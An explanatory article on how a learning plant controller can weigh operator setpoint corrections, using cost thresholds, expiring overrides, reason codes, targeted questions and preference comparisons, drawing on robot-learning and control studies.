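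## What should a learning controller do with a correction it cannot yet explain?

Suppose operator A raises the oxygen setpoint from 1.5 to 2.0 mg/L, and no objective on the controller's list explains the change well. It may take days to find out why A did it, and the tank has to run in the meantime. The engineer who writes the controller's rules therefore has to decide whether the controller should obey A now, keep the change for this shift or for A's later shifts, and adopt it for the whole plant.

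Each decision needs more evidence than the last because it assumes more. Obeying assumes only that 2.0 is reasonable tonight, and A may have seen something the controller can't. Keeping 2.0 for A's later shifts assumes that A's reason will still hold then. Adopting it for every shift assumes that the reason holds whoever is on duty. A reason that holds on every shift also holds tonight, so the wider claim can't be more probable than the narrower one. After a single correction, an engineer might put the three probabilities at 80%, 30% and 4%.

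### The threshold for adoption

Suppose that a needless offset wastes $1,000 of electricity a year, and that ignoring a real constraint costs 20 times as much, or $20,000. If p is the probability that the constraint is real, then:

expected cost of adopting = (1 − p) × $1,000

expected cost of ignoring = p × $20,000

The two are equal when p is 1/21, so adoption is the better choice once p exceeds about 5%. In general, if ignoring a real constraint does R times as much harm as adopting a needless one, the threshold is 1 ÷ (1 + R). When the correction only concerns A's comfort, ignoring it causes little more than some extra typing, so R might be 1 and the threshold 50%.

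A correction that loosens a limit needs much stronger evidence than one that adds a constraint. Suppose the controller never goes below 1.5 mg/L, and A wants to remove that minimum. If the minimum is needless, keeping it wastes $1,000 a year. If it protects something, removing it costs $20,000. Removal pays only when the probability that the minimum is needless exceeds 20/21, or about 95%. An engineer who is 50% sure has far too little evidence to remove the minimum, even though the same certainty would be far more than enough to add a constraint.

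It isn't always obvious whether a correction moves the plant towards its limits or away from them. Extra oxygen, for example, moves the tank away from an ammonia breach but closer to other limits, such as blower capacity, so the engineer has to check every limit.

The 5% threshold also assumes that the costs of separate offsets add up. Under that assumption, a plant that adopts ten offsets, each with a 10% chance of being real, can expect to waste $9,000 and avoid a loss of $20,000. But each new restriction can cost more than the one before, and ten may leave the controller with no room to optimise, as happened with the refinery optimiser that Boder examined. The plant should therefore retest old restrictions before adding more.

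The calculation leaves out the option of asking A, which is most valuable when the probability is close to the threshold. At a probability of 5%, adopting has an expected cost of $950 and ignoring one of $1,000, so a perfect answer would be worth $950. Even an answer that is wrong one time in ten would be worth about $755. At 90%, a perfect answer would be worth only $100, because the plant should adopt the constraint anyway.

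### Accepting a setpoint for a limited time

A controller can obey a correction without learning anything permanent from it. The mining company Doe Run uses a controller like this at its Buick mill in Missouri. The mill separates lead, zinc and copper minerals by flotation, in which air bubbles carry the wanted mineral to the surface as froth. The controller is an expert system, meaning it is built mainly from explicit rules, and it adjusts settings such as froth speed.

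*Processing Marcasite Copper Ore with Iron Depressant, Hybrid Reagents, Advanced Data Analytics* (Mang, Steimel and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that an operator who disagrees with it can disengage, give a new setpoint and engage again. For the next 30 minutes, the system stays within 10% of the new setpoint, which the paper calls honouring the operator's decision while "cross checking" it.

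In the aeration tank, an entry of 2.0 would keep the controller between 1.8 and 2.2 for half an hour. If the tank takes an hour to respond to more air, that is too short to see whether the change helped. An operator with a lasting reason for the change might also have to enter 2.0 up to 24 times in a 12-hour shift, and a system that learned from those entries would have to count them as one decision. Mang and colleagues, who all work for Doe Run, give no figures on how often operators use the rule or how it affects the results. Another plant would have to choose its own time and percentage.

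Herrmann (2026), in *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*, argues generally for changes that expire. Some truck drivers switch off their emergency braking assistant near motorway entrances, where it can brake needlessly, and then forget to switch it on again. A button that suspends the assistant for a set time would prevent this. A time limit would also help with the refinery clamps that operators leave in place after a disturbance. Herrmann adds that frequent, similar interventions are a sign that the system needs a permanent change, and that people should make the final decision about it. This design argument is untested, since Herrmann knows of no complete system of this kind.

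Automatic expiry suits loosened limits better than tightened ones. If A enters 3.0 because the mixer has failed, and the entry expires at the handover, the solids sink. Given the 20-to-1 costs, a tightened limit should stay until somebody confirms that the plant no longer needs it, while a loosened one should expire unless somebody renews it. The incoming operator should see both kinds of limit on the screen.

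### Reason codes and comments

The cheapest way to get the missing reason is a short list that appears when the operator enters the setpoint. Each code can tell the controller how long to keep the change:

| Reason code | What the controller does | When the change ends |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment fault | Keeps the setting on every shift | When maintenance confirms the repair |
| Sensor looks wrong | Keeps the setting and stops learning from that sensor | When a technician has checked the sensor |
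| Unusual load expected | Keeps the setting across the handover if necessary | When the load has passed |
| My preference | Stores the change as evidence of an operator offset | When the operator goes off duty |
| Other or not sure | Obeys and saves a question for later | When somebody reviews it |

A fixed list can't include a reason that nobody has thought of, so operators also need room for a comment, which can be just a few words. In simulated tasks with a robot arm, FLEX learned the person's objective after one or two typed corrections. But it uses a comment only to work out which features matter, and ignores information about how much they matter, such as a request to stay "even further" from a laptop. Similarly, a controller could use the comment "solids settling" to add suspended solids to its list, but it would still have to learn from the setpoints how much weight to give them.

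The controller shouldn't turn an operator's stated reason into a rule word for word. Mang and colleagues warn against this with the example of an operator who adds a chemical "when the Pb [lead] grade in that stream is over 1.0%". The operator considers more than that number, and the rule can become useless or harmful if the sensor drifts. Mang and colleagues often prefer to use the change between two readings, because drift barely affects it.

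They also show how a repeated correction can become part of the controller. Operators at Buick used to disengage the system and reset the froth speed when the ore suddenly became richer or poorer, because a controller that had already reached its target reacted too slowly or not at all. The zinc content can double within 20 minutes and fall back within an hour.

Engineers added a conditional rule instead of a fixed offset. When the ore's metal content jumps, the system now records the froth depth, and it changes the froth speed only if the depth then jumps too. It waits because the X-ray analyser samples the incoming ore for only about one minute in six, so a jump in the reading may involve very little material. The rule uses the operators' reason for the correction and checks that the reason applies, which is safer than copying their usual setpoint.

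### Telling the person what is unclear

When a code or comment isn't enough, the controller can ask about a particular gap. In *Robots That Know What to Ask*, Merker and colleagues ran a user study to test whether this leads to better answers. Twelve people taught a real robot arm to carry a mug by guiding the arm by hand. They knew that the mug had to stay upright, close to the table, and away from a laptop and from people. The robot's earlier demonstrations had taught it too little about the distance to people in one task and to the laptop in the other.

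Each participant gave three more demonstrations per task under each of three conditions. The robot asked for them without guidance, after showing the movement it had learned so far, or by naming the feature it was uncertain about. The outcome was the change in reward, scaled by the range of rewards across the test movements.

| How the robot asked | Change in reward | Workload score | People who preferred it |
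|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | −0.018 | 28.1 | 2 |
| Showed its current movement | −0.016 | 28.3 | 5 |
| Named the uncertain feature | +0.021 | 25.6 | 5 |

Naming the feature gave a significantly better result than either alternative (p < .001), but workload and preference did not differ significantly. Extra demonstrations without this information made the robot perform slightly worse on average.

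Much of the benefit came from how the robot used the answers. After naming a feature, it treated the new demonstrations as informative about that feature and gave them little weight for the others. Without this weighting, the same demonstrations produced a change of −0.017. When Merker and colleagues applied the weighting in all three conditions, the differences were no longer significant (p ≥ .183). But without the explanation, there is no good reason to assume that people are concentrating on the right feature. A plant should therefore store the question with the answer, so that the controller has a record of what the operator was thinking about.

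People's demonstrations also became less consistent about the other features after the robot named one. If a controller asks A to show how to keep the solids suspended, A may pay less attention to energy than usual, and the controller shouldn't conclude that A has stopped caring about it.

The robot in this study always named the right feature because the researchers had created the gap, whereas a plant would first have to find it. The timing of A's entry, which Wang and colleagues treat as a clue to its cause, could narrow the question to the signals that changed just before the entry.

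### Choosing between two settings

An operator who can't explain a preference may still be able to choose between two options. But the choice has to be one where the possible reasons would lead to different answers. If operator A could be choosing 2.0 because of ammonia or because of mixing, the controller should ask on a night with little ammonia, when only mixing still favours 2.0 over 1.5.

Suppose the better option has a cost one unit lower than the other. With β = 2, the Boltzmann model predicts that A will pick it 88% of the time. If the two reasons started out equally likely, a single answer raises one of them to 88%. That is enough to add a constraint at the 5% threshold but not to remove one at the 95% threshold.

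*Asking Smarter Questions* tests a way to choose the pairs automatically. The method keeps what the robot has learned about well-taught features, discards what it has learned about poorly taught ones, and then picks the question expected to reduce the remaining uncertainty most. In simulations, this gave 13% more reward than the standard method after five questions.

Twelve people then answered ten questions on each of two tasks, with and without the new method, and with and without being told which feature was unclear. The method and the added information each improved what the robot learned (p < .001 for each), and they worked better together than separately (p = .002). Telling people what was unclear also lowered their workload (p = .002).

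However, a controller can ask too many questions about the unclear feature alone. In simulations with one poorly taught feature, performance peaked after a few such questions and then declined, because the answers didn't show how to balance that feature against the others. One participant wasn't "sure how much to prioritize" it. After a few questions about mixing, a controller should ask about complete trade-offs, including the cost of the air.

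Comparisons can also supply the whole objective function of a predictive controller, which plans several moves ahead and picks the plan that minimises that function. In *Learning the MPC objective function from human preferences*, Krupa, El Hasnaouy and colleagues (2025) in effect apply the Boltzmann model with β = 1 to choices between two recorded runs. They adjust the objective function until it predicts the choices well, and the controller then uses it. They tested the method on a simulated system of three masses joined by springs, with 50 recorded runs. A formula made the choices in place of a human, always picking the run with the lower value of the true objective function.

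| Comparisons used | Correct predictions on 500 new pairs | Average cost above the ideal controller |
|---|---|---|
| None (random objective) | 82.6% | 83% |
| 20 | 92.0% | 36% |
| 100 | 95.0% | 23% |
| 400 | 99.4% | 4% |
| 1,000 | 99.8% | 1.3% |

The first row shows that even a random objective can predict most of the choices and still control the system badly. It probably predicted them because the runs started from different positions, so one run often looked better under almost any objective.

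In a second test, the formula ranked runs higher if they settled quickly. With 20 comparisons, the learned objective predicted 90.6% of new choices, compared with 83.2% for a random one, but the system typically took 16 steps to settle instead of 10. A plant should therefore judge a learned objective by how the controller runs in a simulator rather than by how many of the operators' choices the objective predicts.

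Real comparisons also take time. *Efficient Controller Learning from Human Preferences and Numerical Data* (2026) points out that each new one requires two experiments with the controller running. If each experiment took a 12-hour shift, 100 comparisons would take 100 days, and the load would differ between shifts. Reusing old runs is much faster, since Krupa and colleagues' 50 runs can form 1,225 different pairs.

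In *Human-in-the-loop* (2025), Wang, Xu and Jones compare two consecutive time steps instead, and prove that under certain assumptions their controller reaches the preferred setting and remains stable. In a slow tank, though, an operator would see little difference between one minute and the next. *Personalized Building Climate Control with Contextual Preferential Bayesian Optimization* (2025) asks a simulated occupant for one either/or answer a day, which is closer to the pace of a treatment plant.

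### Changing the conditions instead of the setpoint

Ngui and colleagues showed that moving a laptop away from a fixed robot path can identify the laptop as the problem. They also tested a preference that applies only when the robot is carrying an open cup, in which case it has to avoid the laptop. They gave their models equal numbers of examples with an open cup and with a closed cup, and marked the closed-cup examples "no preference". An older method with no information about the cup learned the same preference for both cups. Two of the new models had almost no error with the closed cup, although in simpler tests they kept the robot away from too large an area.

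The "no preference" examples would be easy to copy in a plant simulator. An engineer could hold the setpoint at 1.5 and have A mark the situations where that is fine and those where it isn't. A could also lower the simulated load until 1.5 became just acceptable. Ngui and colleagues suggest that edits at this boundary could reveal how much a preference is worth, but leave that for future work.

### A review with several operators

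A plant-wide change should normally go through a review, because one operator can't show what holds for everyone, and even four leave the shared offset uncertain. The operators should write down their answers separately before they talk. If one answer makes a reason 88% likely, a second independent answer that agrees raises this to 98%, which is enough even to remove a limit. The second answer adds much less if that operator has just heard the first one's answer or learned the same explanation from the same trainer.

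In the review, the group should agree on a measurement that would answer the question, rather than vote. A vote would have gone 3 to 1 against the operator who had noticed that solids settle at 1.5.

### What asking costs

The two robot studies are only partly reassuring about workload. *Asking Smarter Questions* compares its participants with those in the earlier demonstration study. Physical demand scored 3.8 for answering comparisons and 31.7 for guiding the arm (p = .002). With physical demand excluded, the workload scores were 20.1 and 22.7, not a significant difference. Typing a setpoint takes hardly any physical effort, so a control room would gain little from the lower physical demand of comparisons.

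The participants also had no other job while they taught the robot. An operator may be dealing with several alarms, and the pipeline controllers whom Terranova and Wagner describe already spent about a sixth of their time talking. During a disturbance, the learning controller should apply the correction and ask about it at a quieter moment on the same shift, before the operator forgets the reason or goes home.

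An operator may also make up a plausible reason afterwards, especially for a habit. Nobody seems to have directly measured how often this happens in control rooms. *Personalized Building Climate Control with Contextual Preferential Bayesian Optimization* uses comparisons between options partly because people's direct ratings tend to be noisy, biased and inconsistent, but an operator's choice doesn't prove that the reason they give for it is true.

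The wording of a question can also suggest the answer. When Merker and colleagues' robot named a feature, nearly everyone later reported concentrating on it. That was the purpose of the request, but an operator who reads "Are you worried about solids?" may say yes because it sounds sensible. It's better to ask an open question first and then check the answer against later behaviour. If A says the extra air is for mixing, A should stop adding it after the mixer is repaired. Changing the controller's proposal, as in the test for habits, is another check.

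The last risk is that operators will make fewer corrections if each one leads to a question or a record with their name on it. Herrmann argues that many employees will dare to reject an AI system's result only if their organisation backs them, but offers no data. The evidence from plants is indirect. Operators at the English coal plant left soot for the next shift, which shows that people react to being measured. Supervisors at Buncefield left gauge faults unlogged, which suggests that the effort of reporting may also put people off.

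A plant could test whether the reason prompt discourages corrections by turning it on in randomly chosen weeks. If operators make fewer corrections in those weeks under similar loads, the prompt is discouraging them. The controller would then be losing corrections it needs, and a drop in their number would not mean that its proposals had improved.
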